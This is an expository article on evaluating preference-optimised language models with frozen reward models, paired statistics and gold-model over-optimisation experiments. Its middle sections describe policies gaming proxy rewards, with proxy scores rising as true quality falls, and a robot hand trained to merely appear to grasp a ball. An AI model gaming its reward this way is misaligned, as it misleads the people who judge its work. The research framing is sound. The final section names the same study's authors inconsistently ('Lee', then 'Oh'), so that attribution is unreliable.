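# Scoring preference-optimised language models with a frozen reward model and greedy decoding

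## How the score is computed

Scoring with a frozen reward model is a way to compare versions of a language model on free-form prompts, such as requests for a wedding toast or travel advice, which have many acceptable answers and no answer key. Each version writes one answer to every prompt on a fixed list. A second model, called the reward model or judge, then assigns each prompt and answer a single number meant to reflect how much people would like the answer. The judge is "frozen" because its weights stay the same for every version. The versions write by greedy decoding, which adds the most probable next token (a word or piece of a word) at each step instead of drawing one at random.

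Researchers mostly use the method on models that have gone through preference optimisation, one of the last stages of training a chat model. After pretraining alone, a model only continues text. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It gives the right name, then continues with state governors and calendar facts. Tülu 3 405B, which has gone through the later training stages, answers in two sentences and stops.

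In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model to reproduce good example answers token by token. The result is the SFT checkpoint. Preference optimisation starts from this checkpoint and uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, in which raters have marked the better one. Training shifts the model towards answers like the marked one and away from answers like the other. The model under training is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning, and can be thought of as a probability distribution over all possible answers to a prompt.

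In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers fit a reward model to the raters' choices, let the policy write answers, and adjust the policy so that its answers score higher, with a penalty for drifting far from the SFT checkpoint. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) leaves out the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to rewrite the same objective as a loss on the policy's own probabilities. Write x for the prompt, a for the answer the raters chose, b for the one they rejected, π for the policy and π₀ for the SFT checkpoint. The loss on one pair is

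−log σ( β log( π(a|x) / π₀(a|x) ) − β log( π(b|x) / π₀(b|x) ) )

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how closely training keeps the policy to the checkpoint. The loss falls when the policy raises the chosen answer's probability, relative to the checkpoint, more than the rejected answer's. Each β log(π/π₀) term acts as a built-in reward. This reward is different for every DPO policy, so comparing two policies on a common scale requires an external judge.

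The reward model is usually a slightly modified language model. In the standard design that Lambert describes, developers add a linear layer that maps the network's internal state at the last token to a single number. They train the model on pairs of answers, after which it can score any prompt and answer, from any policy.

### The procedure

1. Fix the prompts. Every policy gets the same list, and none of them should have trained on it.
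2. Fix the format and the limits. These are the chat template (the markup that separates the user's turn from the model's), any system prompt, the maximum number of tokens in an answer, and the rule for when an answer ends.
3. Decode greedily from each policy, one answer per prompt, until the end-of-answer token appears or the answer hits the cap. Keep the text.
4. Score each stored answer with the frozen judge. The judge has an input template and a numerical precision of its own, and both stay the same for every policy.
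5. Compare prompt by prompt. Subtract the baseline's score from the new policy's score on each prompt, then summarise the differences. The baseline is usually the SFT checkpoint.

*Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters* (2026) describes a procedure that closely matches this one. The researchers generated one greedy answer of at most 1,024 tokens for each prompt and preference setting on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of safety-related requests. They then passed each prompt and answer to two models from the Beaver family. The reward model's output was the helpfulness score, and the cost model's output, with its sign reversed, was the harmlessness score.

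The settings in the second step look like housekeeping, but they can decide the result. In *Training-Free Prompt Selection for Efficient Reinforcement Learning With Partial Rollouts* (2026), greedy decoding sent one reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill, into repetition that never ended, and its accuracy under greedy decoding differed from its accuracy under sampling by 12 to 18 points. Those were mathematics problems with right answers. A reward model faced with the same output would score a loop chopped off at the cap, and the number would depend on where the cap fell. The same researchers used one chat template per model for training and evaluation alike, so that the policy they tested saw inputs in the form it had trained on. Precision deserves a line in the write-up as well. The researchers behind *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) scored answers to 1,000 held-out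 prompts with two open reward models and stated that they ran the larger, a 70-billion-parameter model, in 8-bit integers. (Their answers were samples, eight to a prompt, and not greedy.)

The usual reason for greedy decoding is to reduce noise. Lyngkhoi, Chawla and colleagues (2026), who built the training toolkit AlignTune, compared a base model with two DPO-trained versions of it and used greedy decoding "to minimize stochastic variance". They cite no separate frozen reward model as the judge in that test, so it supports only the choice of decoding. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) gives the same reason at more length, explaining that without sampling, a difference between two models comes from what they learned rather than from chance.

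Greedy decoding removes the variation in a model's answers to the same question, but not the noise that comes from which questions the test happens to include. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates these two sources of noise and illustrates the second with two models that answer 100 true-or-false questions without any randomness. One gets 50 right and the other 52, but the second is not reliably better, because a fresh draw of 100 questions could easily move either count by five. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature (the setting that controls randomness, with zero being greedy) merely to reduce variance, because doing so changes the behaviour being tested. He makes an exception when the low-temperature model is itself the object of study, so a greedy score is best read as a measurement of the greedy policy.

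Researchers use a frozen reward model mostly for practical reasons. They must pay human raters and wait for their ratings at every new checkpoint, and a second panel never quite reproduces the first panel's ratings. A reward model needs only one pass through a network per answer. A closer alternative is an LLM judge, a general language model that researchers prompt to compare or grade answers. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* used a dated version of GPT-4.1-mini to rank two anonymised answers to each of 805 prompts. Such a ranking doesn't show how much better one answer is, and every new pair of models needs a new round of calls. A reward model gives each answer its own score, so for ten policies and 200 prompts, 2,000 scores are enough for all 45 head-to-head comparisons, while a pairwise judge would need 9,000 calls. Researchers can also keep an open reward model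 on their own disk, where no provider can update or retire it. These advantages don't make the score accurate. Training that optimises hard against a reward model can raise the score while the answers get worse, a failure called over-optimisation.

### What a single score leaves undetermined

Most reward models that learn from pairs rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons in which every item has a hidden strength. For a prompt x and two answers a and b, with r(x,a) and r(x,b) for their rewards, it puts the probability that a rater picks a at

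P(a beats b) = exp(r(x,a)) / ( exp(r(x,a)) + exp(r(x,b)) )

Divide the top and the bottom by exp(r(x,a)) and the fraction becomes 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x,a) − r(x,b)))), which is the sigmoid of the gap:

P(a beats b) = σ( r(x,a) − r(x,b) )

Training adjusts the reward model's weights to make the raters' choices as probable as possible, by minimising −log σ(r(x,a) − r(x,b)) over the pairs, where x is the prompt, a is the answer the raters chose and b is the one they rejected.

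If we add to the reward a quantity c(x) that depends only on the prompt, the difference between the rewards for answers a and b becomes (r(x,a) + c(x)) − (r(x,b) + c(x)), and c(x) cancels. The predicted probabilities and the loss stay the same, so the data give no reason to prefer one choice of c(x) over another. Rafailov and colleagues formally define two reward functions as equivalent when their difference depends only on the prompt, and state that equivalent functions give the same distribution of preferences. They call this a well-known under-specification in such models.

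Suppose one reward model gives two policies 3.0 and 2.5 for a recipe, and −1.0 and −1.5 for a letter of condolence. Another gives them 1.0 and 0.5 for the recipe, and 4.0 and 3.5 for the letter. Both reward models score the first policy 0.5 higher on each task, and preference data can only teach them such differences between responses to the same prompt. Yet both policies look better at recipes under the first reward model and better at condolence letters under the second.

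The reward model's scores have a separate free constant for each prompt because raters normally compare two answers to the same prompt. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that the theory also allows comparisons between answers to different prompts, and a reward model trained on enough of these would have only one free constant for all prompts. In practice, a network also uses the same weights for every prompt, so its constants will not vary at random, but they still have no established meaning. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that a single reward is not the probability that an answer is good, and that obtaining this probability requires a calibration step.

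Scores from different reward models are even harder to compare, because their spread can differ as well as their level. Haque, Islam and Karray (2026), in *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents*, trained a separate reward model for each of their set-ups. On TinyStories, a corpus of simple children's stories, the SFT checkpoint of a 70-million-parameter model scored +6.61 on average, while that of a 410-million-parameter model from the same family scored −4.28. The smaller model's average was almost eleven points higher, though its perplexity, a standard measure of fluency on which lower is better, was 51.4 against the larger model's 6.5. The standard deviations were 1.63 and 4.14, so a one-point gap also means something different on each scale. Haque and colleagues say that readers should not compare absolute values across set-ups, and they used a shared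 reward model where they compared different models.

Researchers who want to use several judges can report a ratio instead. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, where the task was to pick the best of eight answers, divides its method's lead over a baseline by the baseline's lead over a random pick. Shifting or stretching a judge's scale does not change this ratio.

### Paired differences and the win rate

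When two policies A and B answer the same prompts, the free constant cancels in the difference between their scores. Let aᵢ and bᵢ be the judge's scores for their answers to prompt i, and let dᵢ = aᵢ − bᵢ. The mean paired difference is the average of the dᵢ over all n prompts, which equals A's mean score minus B's. Two published averages are therefore comparable if they come from the same judge and the same list of prompts, but not if the lists differ, because the constants no longer match.

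The standard error measures how far the mean difference would typically wander if the researchers drew a new list of prompts from the same source. With s for the standard deviation of the dᵢ, it is s/√n, and the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard errors gives the usual 95% interval. The variance behind it, set out in *Decoupling Perception from Description* (2026) among other places, is

Var(d) = σA² + σB² − 2ρσAσB

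where σA and σB are the standard deviations of the two policies' scores across prompts and ρ is the correlation between them. When the same prompts draw high scores from both policies, ρ is positive and the last term takes away variance that the policies have in common. Miller calls this a "free" reduction and asks authors to publish the correlation along with the standard errors, so that a reader can work out the paired figure. Pairing can backfire. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) notes that a negative correlation could increase the variance, though the usual expectation is a positive one, because a hard question tends to be hard for both models. Its title carries another caution, that normal-theory intervals become unreliable below a few hundred data points.

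The judge win rate is the share of prompts on which dᵢ is above zero. Two greedy policies with similar weights will sometimes produce identical text and tie, and the write-up should state whether a tie counts as half a win. Because the win rate uses only the sign of each difference, it does not depend on the judge's scale, but it also leaves out the margins. Suppose A loses 120 of 200 prompts by 0.2 each and wins the other 80 by 1.55 each. Its mean difference is +0.5 and its win rate is 40%. Whether A is the better policy depends on whether one cares more about frequent small losses or less frequent, larger gains, and reporting both numbers lets the reader decide.

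The win rate is the percentage of prompts on which a model's answer scores higher, which is different from the judge's predicted probability that a rater would prefer that answer. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a score gap of 0.5 corresponds to a probability of σ(0.5), or 62%, so the judge predicts that about 62 of a hundred raters shown those two answers would choose the higher-scoring one. A win rate can make a model's lead look far more decisive than these probabilities do. If A led by 0.1 on every prompt, its win rate would be 100%, but the judge would predict only a 52% chance that a rater would prefer A's answer on any given prompt.

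### An example with 200 prompts

In a hypothetical test, a DPO policy and its SFT checkpoint each answer the same 200 prompts. The mean paired difference in score is 0.5. Each policy's scores have a standard deviation of 2 across prompts, and the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.8.

If the analyst treats the paired scores as two unrelated samples, the variance of the difference is 4 + 4 = 8 and the standard error is √8/√200 = 0.20. Accounting for the pairing reduces the variance to 4 + 4 − 2 × 0.8 × 2 × 2 = 1.6 and the standard error to √1.6/√200 = 0.089. If the scores are also assumed to follow a normal distribution, each variance implies a win rate of Φ(0.5/√variance), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

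| | Pairing ignored | Pairing used |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the difference | 8 | 1.6 |
| Standard error of the mean | 0.20 | 0.089 |
| 95% interval for the mean | 0.11 to 0.89 | 0.32 to 0.68 |
| Win rate under a normal model | 57% | 65% |

The mean is the same in both columns, and both intervals exclude zero. If the mean difference were 0.3, the unpaired interval would run from −0.09 to 0.69 and the analyst would report no clear effect, while the paired interval would still be well above zero. To reach the paired precision without pairing, the analyst would need five times as many prompts, or 1,000. Pairing often helps less on real benchmarks. For HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimated the smallest detectable gap between two typical models at 11 percentage points without pairing and 8 with it.

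The two win rates differ because they estimate different quantities, not because one is more precise. The 65% estimates how often the DPO policy's answer outscores the checkpoint's answer to the same prompt, which is what "win rate" means. The 57% estimates how often it would outscore the checkpoint's answer to a different prompt, picked at random. Bradley–Terry training doesn't determine this second quantity, because the free constant c(x) doesn't cancel when the prompts differ. Adding a different c(x) to the scores for each prompt leaves the paired column unchanged but alters the unpaired column, since the extra spread increases both standard deviations. Two judges that predict identical preferences on every prompt could therefore give different unpaired win rates for the same answers.

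### A published recipe that leaves the pairing out

Haque and colleagues trained five small models (70 to 410 million parameters) on each of three text corpora, giving fifteen set-ups. Each set-up went through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), reward-model training and 250 steps of PPO (proximal policy optimisation, the classic reinforcement-learning algorithm for preference optimisation). The preference pairs were synthetic. The rejected text was a good text cut short, a good text with its sentences shuffled, or a passage from another example. For each set-up, they scored the SFT checkpoint and the PPO policy on 200 held-out prompts, using the same reward model that PPO had trained against. They do not state whether the answers were greedy or sampled.

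The paper estimated the win rate as Φ(Δ/√(σ²PPO + σ²SFT)), where Δ is the mean gain in reward, instead of counting wins. This formula, used in the left-hand column of the table above, has no term for the correlation between the two sets of scores. The largest gain came from the 410-million-parameter model on TinyStories, where Δ was 1.355 and the standard deviations were 3.48 and 4.14, which gives a win rate of 59.9%. The paper does not report the correlation. If it were 0.5, the same normal model with pairing would give 64%, and if it were 0.8, 71%. The formula also puts the win rate above 50% whenever Δ is positive, so it cannot reveal a case like the one above, where a policy gains on average but loses on most prompts.

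The error bars also omit the correlation between paired scores. Haque and colleagues report 95% intervals for their three significant gains, and applying the unpaired formula to their published means and standard deviations reproduces all three intervals to two decimal places. If the correlations are positive, as expected, the intervals are too wide and the evidence for these gains is stronger than it appears.

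An unpaired comparison can also miss a loss. The paper counts only one significant regression among the fifteen set-ups. On news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, the 160-million-parameter model lost 0.198 points after PPO, which is about 1.6 unpaired standard errors and below the usual threshold for significance. In a paired test, the loss would pass that threshold if the correlation between the two checkpoints' rewards were above roughly 0.35. Haque and colleagues already had the per-prompt rewards, which they used to compute their intervals. If both checkpoints answered the same 200 prompts, as the design implies, the paired test only requires subtracting one reward from the other for each prompt.

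## A fixed reward model treated as the truth

A paired difference measures how far apart two policies are on the judge's scale. It can't show that the higher-scoring answers are better, which requires an independent record of what people prefer. Human ratings are the obvious record, but they are expensive, and detecting small effects takes a great many of them. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this expense by stipulating that one large reward model's scores were the true preference. They could then get the "true" score of any answer, at any point in training, by running that model.

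### The gold-model design

Gao and colleagues call the stipulated truth the gold reward model. Theirs had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, an OpenAI project that trained GPT-3 models to follow instructions. The experiment had four steps:

1. A policy wrote pairs of answers to the same prompts, and the gold model marked the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. This produced 100,000 synthetic comparisons, of which the researchers held back 10% for testing.
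2. They trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on the other 90,000. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.
3. They optimised a policy against one of the proxies. The policy had 1.2 billion parameters in most runs and 6 billion in a few.
4. The gold model scored the optimised policy's answers.

The gold model stands in for the human raters, and the proxy stands in for the reward model that a developer would train on their ratings. In a real project the developer can compute only the proxy's score, but here the researchers can compute both scores and measure the gap between them. They don't use the gold model in the third step, whereas Haque and colleagues trained and scored each policy with the same reward model.

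The researchers optimised against the proxy in two ways. One was PPO, in most runs without the penalty for drifting from the initial policy. The other was best-of-n selection, which doesn't change the policy's weights. The policy samples n answers to a prompt, and the researchers keep the one the proxy scores highest. A larger n means stronger optimisation against the proxy.

To measure how far each method had moved the policy, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a starting policy π₀ and an optimised policy π, it is the average of log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) over the answers y that π writes. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as π favours answers that π₀ would rarely have written. For best-of-n selection no measurement is necessary, because a formula gives the divergence directly:

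KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The logarithm is natural and the unit is called the nat. Choosing the best of 1,000 answers costs 5.9 nats.

Reward models have no natural zero, so Gao and colleagues shifted each one until the starting policy's average score was 0. They also rescaled the gold scores to a variance of 1. A gold score of 0.5 therefore means half a standard deviation above the starting policy's average.

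### How the gold score rises and falls

In these experiments the gold score at first rose along with the proxy score. As optimisation continued, the proxy score kept rising while the gold score levelled off and then fell. Two short formulas fit the gold curves well. With d = √KL and R for the gain in average gold score, they are

R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n selection

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

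The coefficient α sets how much early optimisation gains, and β sets how quickly losses offset those gains. Gao and colleagues fitted both separately for each method.

Take α = 1 and β = 0.2 as an illustration of the best-of-n formula. The gain is d − 0.2d², whose slope is 1 − 0.4d. The slope reaches zero at d = 2.5, where the gain is 2.5 × 0.5 = 1.25, and the gain is back to zero at d = 5. Converting d into the number of sampled answers shows how unevenly the rise and the fall are spread:

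| Answers per prompt (n) | KL in nats | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 200 billion | 25 | 5 | 0 |

With these coefficients, best-of-n selection gets most of its gain from the first ten answers. The gain peaks at about 1,400 answers, and nobody would sample enough to lose all of it.

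In the reinforcement-learning formula, the gain peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at exp(α/β), about 2.7 times as far out. The same values of α and β can't be used in both formulas, because PPO uses far more KL than best-of-n selection for a similar change in reward. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL is a poor measure for comparing methods, although it gives clean curves within each one. They also note that the reinforcement-learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0 and probably doesn't hold near there.

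They found both formulas by trying candidates on the data, which normally leaves some doubt about whether the fit means much. For best-of-n, however, they chose the formula using runs of up to 1,000 answers, and only then collected data for up to 60,000. The formula predicted the new part of the curve well.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to optimisation pushing the policy towards answers unlike those the proxy was trained on, where the proxy's scores are less closely tied to the gold model's. Simple random noise in the proxy would not cause a fall. If the proxy's score equals the gold score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, selecting for a high proxy score selects partly for lucky noise but still raises the gold score. When the noise has the same variance as the gold score, each point gained on the proxy brings half a point on the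 gold model.

Larger proxies were less prone to over-optimisation. The coefficients changed smoothly with proxy size, and in the reinforcement-learning fits α could stay the same for every proxy while β shrank as the proxies grew. More training data also helped, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Policy size mattered less than one might expect. The 6-billion-parameter policy started higher and gained less than the 1.2-billion one, but both peaked at almost the same KL. Adding a KL penalty to PPO acted like early stopping and did not raise the gold score attainable at a given KL distance, though the researchers say this result may be sensitive to their settings.

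### The same curve in a 2026 experiment

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) used the four-step design to test a remedy for over-optimisation. In their main experiment, they trained 1-billion-parameter Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts. The gold model was Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, an open 8-billion-parameter reward model. They measured the share of posts for which it scored the policy's summary above a human-written one.

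The SFT checkpoint won 15.7% of these comparisons. Ordinary reinforcement learning with the Dr.GRPO algorithm raised the win rate to a peak of 55.8%, but it fell to 21.0% by the end of training, even though the proxy's score kept rising. A developer who could see only the proxy's score would have kept the final checkpoint. DPO, which trains no separate proxy, fell much less, from a peak of 52.3% to 49.2% at the end of training.

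The fall doesn't happen in every training run. With a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, and GPT-4.1 Nano as the gold model, the same algorithm raised the win rate on the summaries from 35.6% to 89.9%. On AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, the Qwen model finished slightly below its SFT checkpoint.

For each answer in the training batch, the remedy, SignCert-PO, calculates the smallest change to the proxy's last layer that would make training lower the answer's probability instead of raising it, or vice versa. Answers whose update is easy to reverse get less weight, and those easiest to reverse can count in the opposite direction. The Pythia policy trained this way finished at 60.0%.

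Ono and colleagues chose every method's training settings by the gold model's win rate on the evaluation prompts. This makes all the figures somewhat optimistic, since a developer without a gold model couldn't choose that way, and it favours methods with more settings to try. They tried six values of SignCert-PO's main setting, for example, and three or four for two of its rivals. That alone is unlikely to explain SignCert-PO's lead of almost 11 points over DPO, its nearest rival, but it might explain a lead of one or two points.

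### Why the judge has to stay the same

Suppose a researcher scores policy A with one judge, J₁, and later scores policy B with another, J₂. Writing J(A) for the average score that a judge gives A's answers, the reported change splits into two parts:

J₂(B) − J₁(A) = [ J₁(B) − J₁(A) ] + [ J₂(B) − J₁(B) ]

The first bracket is the difference between the policies, which is what the researcher wants to measure. The second is the difference between two judges' scores for the same answers, which doesn't reflect any improvement in the policy. A researcher who sees only the total can't separate the two. If B appears to gain 0.5, the policy may have improved by 0.5, or the new judge may score everything 0.5 higher. Retraining a judge on the same preference data can cause such a shift, because the data don't determine the overall level of the scores.

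Ono and colleagues' results show that the problem affects more than the overall level of the scores. They scored the same Pythia summarisers again by prompting Gemma-3-27B-it, a general language model from Google, to act as a judge. It belongs to none of the model families in the main experiment.

| Method | What it does | Win rate, Skywork | Win rate, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| UWO | uses three proxies and penalises disagreement between them | 6.1% | 3.5% |
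| Dr.GRPO | ordinary reinforcement learning | 21.0% | 13.3% |
| BSPO | keeps the policy's answers within the range of an earlier policy | 40.4% | 21.9% |
| AdvPO | lowers the reward where the proxy is uncertain | 47.0% | 25.1% |
| SignCert-PO | gives less weight to updates that are easy to reverse | 60.0% | 43.7% |

The five methods rank in the same order under both judges, with SignCert-PO ahead of AdvPO by 13 percentage points under one and almost 19 under the other. But a researcher who had scored AdvPO with Skywork and SignCert-PO with Gemma would have compared 47.0% with 43.7% and concluded that AdvPO was better. These are win rates against a fixed set of human summaries, so they don't depend on the judge's scale, but they still can't be compared across judges.

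A researcher can still replace a judge that turns out to be poor. The safe way is to rescore every policy's stored answers with the new judge and discard the old scores. Recentring the scores, as Gao and colleagues did, is no substitute, because two judges with the same average on the starting policy's answers can still rank answers differently.

Another reason to freeze the gold model in the gold-model design is that it both labels the comparisons and scores the results. If it changed in between, researchers would be testing the proxy against different preferences from those it was trained on. The gap between proxy and gold scores would then mix the proxy's errors with the gold model's drift.

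The argument applies to the judge and not to the proxy. Developers often have good reason to retrain the proxy during training, so that it has seen the kind of answers the policy now writes. Gao and colleagues worked out what their formula implies if a developer covers the distance d in k equal stages and trains a new proxy at each. Assuming that α and β stay the same and that the distances add up, each stage gains (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and k such stages gain

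d(α − β log d + β log k)

Retraining therefore adds βd log k to the gold score. They expect this to stop holding when the stages are very short. The calculation also depends on a single gold model scoring the policy at every stage.

### Why a frozen judge can still be wrong

Freezing a reward model makes its errors consistent. Subtracting one policy's score from another's cancels only the errors that are equal for both answers to a prompt. A policy that writes more of the answers the reward model overrates will therefore consistently score higher across sets of prompts, with narrow error bars.

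An example in Gao and colleagues' appendix shows that a gold model can make such mistakes. The prompt is a riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", and the appendix lists the answers that a 12-million-parameter proxy selected as n grew. With ten answers, the proxy picked "A sponge", which is correct, and the gold model scored it 0.48. With 100, the proxy picked a sentence about tornadoes, and the gold score fell to −0.34, as expected from over-optimisation. With 30,000, it picked an answer describing a pothole as a structural weakness that lets in water and damages passing vehicles. The gold model scored this answer 0.55, higher than the sponge.

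Few people would agree with that last score. But in the experiment the gold score is correct by definition, so the move from the sponge to the pothole counts as an improvement. We can't judge from one riddle how often this happens, and Gao and colleagues warn that single questions follow the average curves only loosely. The riddle does show that the design can support only conditional claims. For example, if people's preferences were exactly those of the gold model, a proxy of this size would stop being a reliable guide for the policy at about this distance, or one training method would hold up better than another. The experiment doesn't test whether people prefer the resulting answers, because no people judge them.

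Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their work. Human labels can themselves depart from what raters want, and the paper cites a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. The paper also cautions that results from the synthetic setting may not carry over to real ones, for instance because reward models resemble one another. The gold model and the proxies all had the GPT-3 architecture. If the proxy and gold models share a mistake, it creates no gap between their scores, and the policy can exploit it without lowering the gold score. The gold score may therefore understate how far a policy has gone wrong by human standards.

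The conditional claim is still useful. If a training method fails even when a reward model's score defines the true preference, it is unlikely to do better with real people, whose preferences are noisier and harder to learn.

### How the gain depends on the amount of preference data

Gao and colleagues saw that more comparisons gave better results, but they found no clean formula for the relationship. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. Let M be the number of comparisons in the proxy's training data and K the policy's KL budget, meaning the largest average divergence from the reference policy that the developer allows. According to their analysis, the best attainable gain in gold score grows roughly as

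√min(log M, K)

Suppose the true rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The best of m such draws lies, on average, about σ√(2 log m) above the mean for large m. A set of M comparisons covers at most 2M different answers and gives no information about others, so even perfect use of the data can only pick the best of 2M, which limits the average gain over the mean to about σ√(2 log 2M). The KL budget separately limits the gain to about σ√(2K), because a policy that must stay close to the reference can't concentrate on a very rare answer. The lower of the two limits applies. Aouad and colleagues also construct a set of comparisons that comes within a constant factor of this combined limit.

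The divergence budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more nats. A smaller budget leaves some of the possible gain unused, and a larger one risks over-optimisation.

To test the formula, the researchers used Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, a 70-billion-parameter reward model, as the gold model. The proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The training data came from 1,000 prompts that users had submitted to LMArena, a public site for comparing chatbots. For each prompt, a fixed 4-billion-parameter reference policy generated 600 answers, which the researchers paired into 300 comparisons. They trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then used each proxy to select from 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts.

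With clean labels, the curve a + b√(log M) fitted the peak gold gains with an R² (the share of the variation that a fitted curve accounts for) of 97% to 99%. Growth in proportion to M or to √M fitted much worse, at 57% and 80% for the smallest proxy. Plain log M fitted almost as well as √(log M) for the smallest proxy, at 99.0% against 99.2%, and a statistical test could not distinguish the two, though it favoured the square root for the two larger proxies. When the researchers added noise that changed about a third of the labels, the R² fell to between 95% and 96%, and log M fitted slightly better for the smallest proxy. There is therefore good evidence that the gain grows very slowly with the amount of data, but the exact form of the curve is less certain.

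The experiment tests the part of the formula that involves M. For each proxy, the researchers took the highest average gold score across the values of n they tried, so they in effect used the gold model to choose n. A developer with only a proxy would have to guess n, and would usually gain less. The researchers either selected among the reference policy's answers or reweighted them to imitate an ideal form of reinforcement learning, without training any policies. They list policy training and human preferences as future work.

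None of this work measures a greedy policy. Aouad and colleagues sampled at temperature 1, where the policy draws each token from its own probabilities. Ono and colleagues did the same for the preference pairs and during training. Gao and colleagues state no temperature, but best-of-n selection needs random sampling, because n greedy answers to one prompt would all be the same. The curves therefore show averages over many possible answers, and the score of a single greedy answer could peak earlier or later in training.

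### Repeating the experiment with another gold model

A result that holds for only one gold model may come from that model's quirks, and swapping in another gold model tests for this. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, a study of which reward models produce the best policies. They trained four language models, with 1 to 3 billion parameters, against each of 13 reward models, on prompts from the public UltraFeedback collection, and repeated every combination three times. They used ArmoRM, an open reward model outside the 13, as the ground truth.

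Developers usually rate reward models by ranking accuracy, the share of test examples on which the model scores the preferred answer above the rejected ones. Shang and colleagues argue that this treats all errors as equally bad when some do no harm. In the reinforcement-learning methods they study, an answer tends to become more probable when its reward is above the policy's current average, and the effect is stronger for answers that the policy already produces often. A wrong score for a below-average answer therefore changes little, provided the score is still below average.

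Some reward errors even help training. In a small simulation, the best answer had a true reward of 1, a mediocre one had 0.8 and all the others had −1. When the policy trained on these true rewards and the mediocre answer was more probable at the start, the policy first put nearly all its probability on that answer and then stalled. When the researchers wrongly gave the mediocre answer −1 as well, the policy moved directly to the best one. This kind of analysis requires stipulating the true reward, because the effect of an error can't be identified without knowing the correct value.

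They then defined a modified accuracy that does not penalise a wrong ranking if all the rejected answers score below the policy's average. It usually predicted the gain in ground-truth reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but the rank correlation was still below 0.4 for every language model and negative in some settings.

Shang and colleagues then repeated the comparison with a different ground-truth reward model, and again with a GPT model that judged which answers were better. They report similar trends in both cases, so the main conclusions still hold: the modified accuracy is usually the better predictor, but neither measure is reliable. These results make it unlikely that the findings are specific to ArmoRM. They are weaker evidence about human preferences, because two reward models and a GPT judge may well share biases that people don't have.

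The weak correlations also matter when researchers choose a judge. Ranking accuracy gave little indication of which reward model would produce the best policy, even though the "true" preference was known exactly and the researchers measured accuracy on prompts from the policies' own training set. Accuracy on RewardBench 2, a public benchmark for reward models, predicted this even less well.

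## When the training judge also gives the score

In the gold-model experiments, one reward model guides the training and another gives the score. Many projects use only one reward model, which picks the better answer in each training pair and later measures how much the policy has improved. Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, trained policies this way in 54 set-ups, three times each, and also tested whether the policies could still answer ordinary benchmark questions.

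### One judge for both jobs

Oh and colleagues tested whether choosing training pairs deliberately works better than choosing them at random. Deliberate selection brought little or no gain in win rate and took about 20 times as long. They used online DPO, in which the policy learns from answers it writes itself. In each round, the policy sampled several answers per prompt, the selection method picked pairs of them, the judge marked the better answer in each pair, and the policy was updated with DPO. The prompts were harmlessness and helpfulness conversations from Anthropic's HH-RLHF data and general instructions from UltraFeedback. After 625 steps, the same judge compared the policy's answers with those of its SFT checkpoint.

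Three of the judges were open reward models: a deliberately weak one built on DeBERTa, a small text encoder; a strong one, Skywork-Reward-V2, built on Qwen3-8B; and a safety judge, Beaver-7B. The researchers also prompted three sizes of GPT-5 to pick the better answer. The policies were Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma-2B, plus Qwen2.5-7B for the GPT-5 runs on UltraFeedback. The researchers mention a separate evaluation judge in one sentence, but their description of the set-up uses each judge for both training and evaluation. They don't state how the policies decoded their evaluation answers, so the win rates may come from sampled answers rather than greedy ones.

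The paper's main text reports that policies trained with DeBERTa often had win rates above 90%, while their benchmark accuracy could fall by more than 10 points. With Skywork as the judge, it reports win rates of around 50–60% for Qwen3-1.7B. The appendix gives means and standard deviations over three random seeds, which make the pattern less clear. The rows below all use random pair selection.

| Judge | Prompts | Policy | Win rate | Change in accuracy (points) |
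|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | harmlessness | Qwen3-1.7B | 0.979 ± 0.013 | −5.3 ± 1.5 |
| DeBERTa | harmlessness | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.737 ± 0.387 | −11.5 ± 16.0 |
| DeBERTa | helpfulness | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.961 ± 0.013 | +2.2 ± 0.9 |
| Skywork | harmlessness | Qwen3-1.7B | 0.609 ± 0.032 | +1.2 ± 0.1 |
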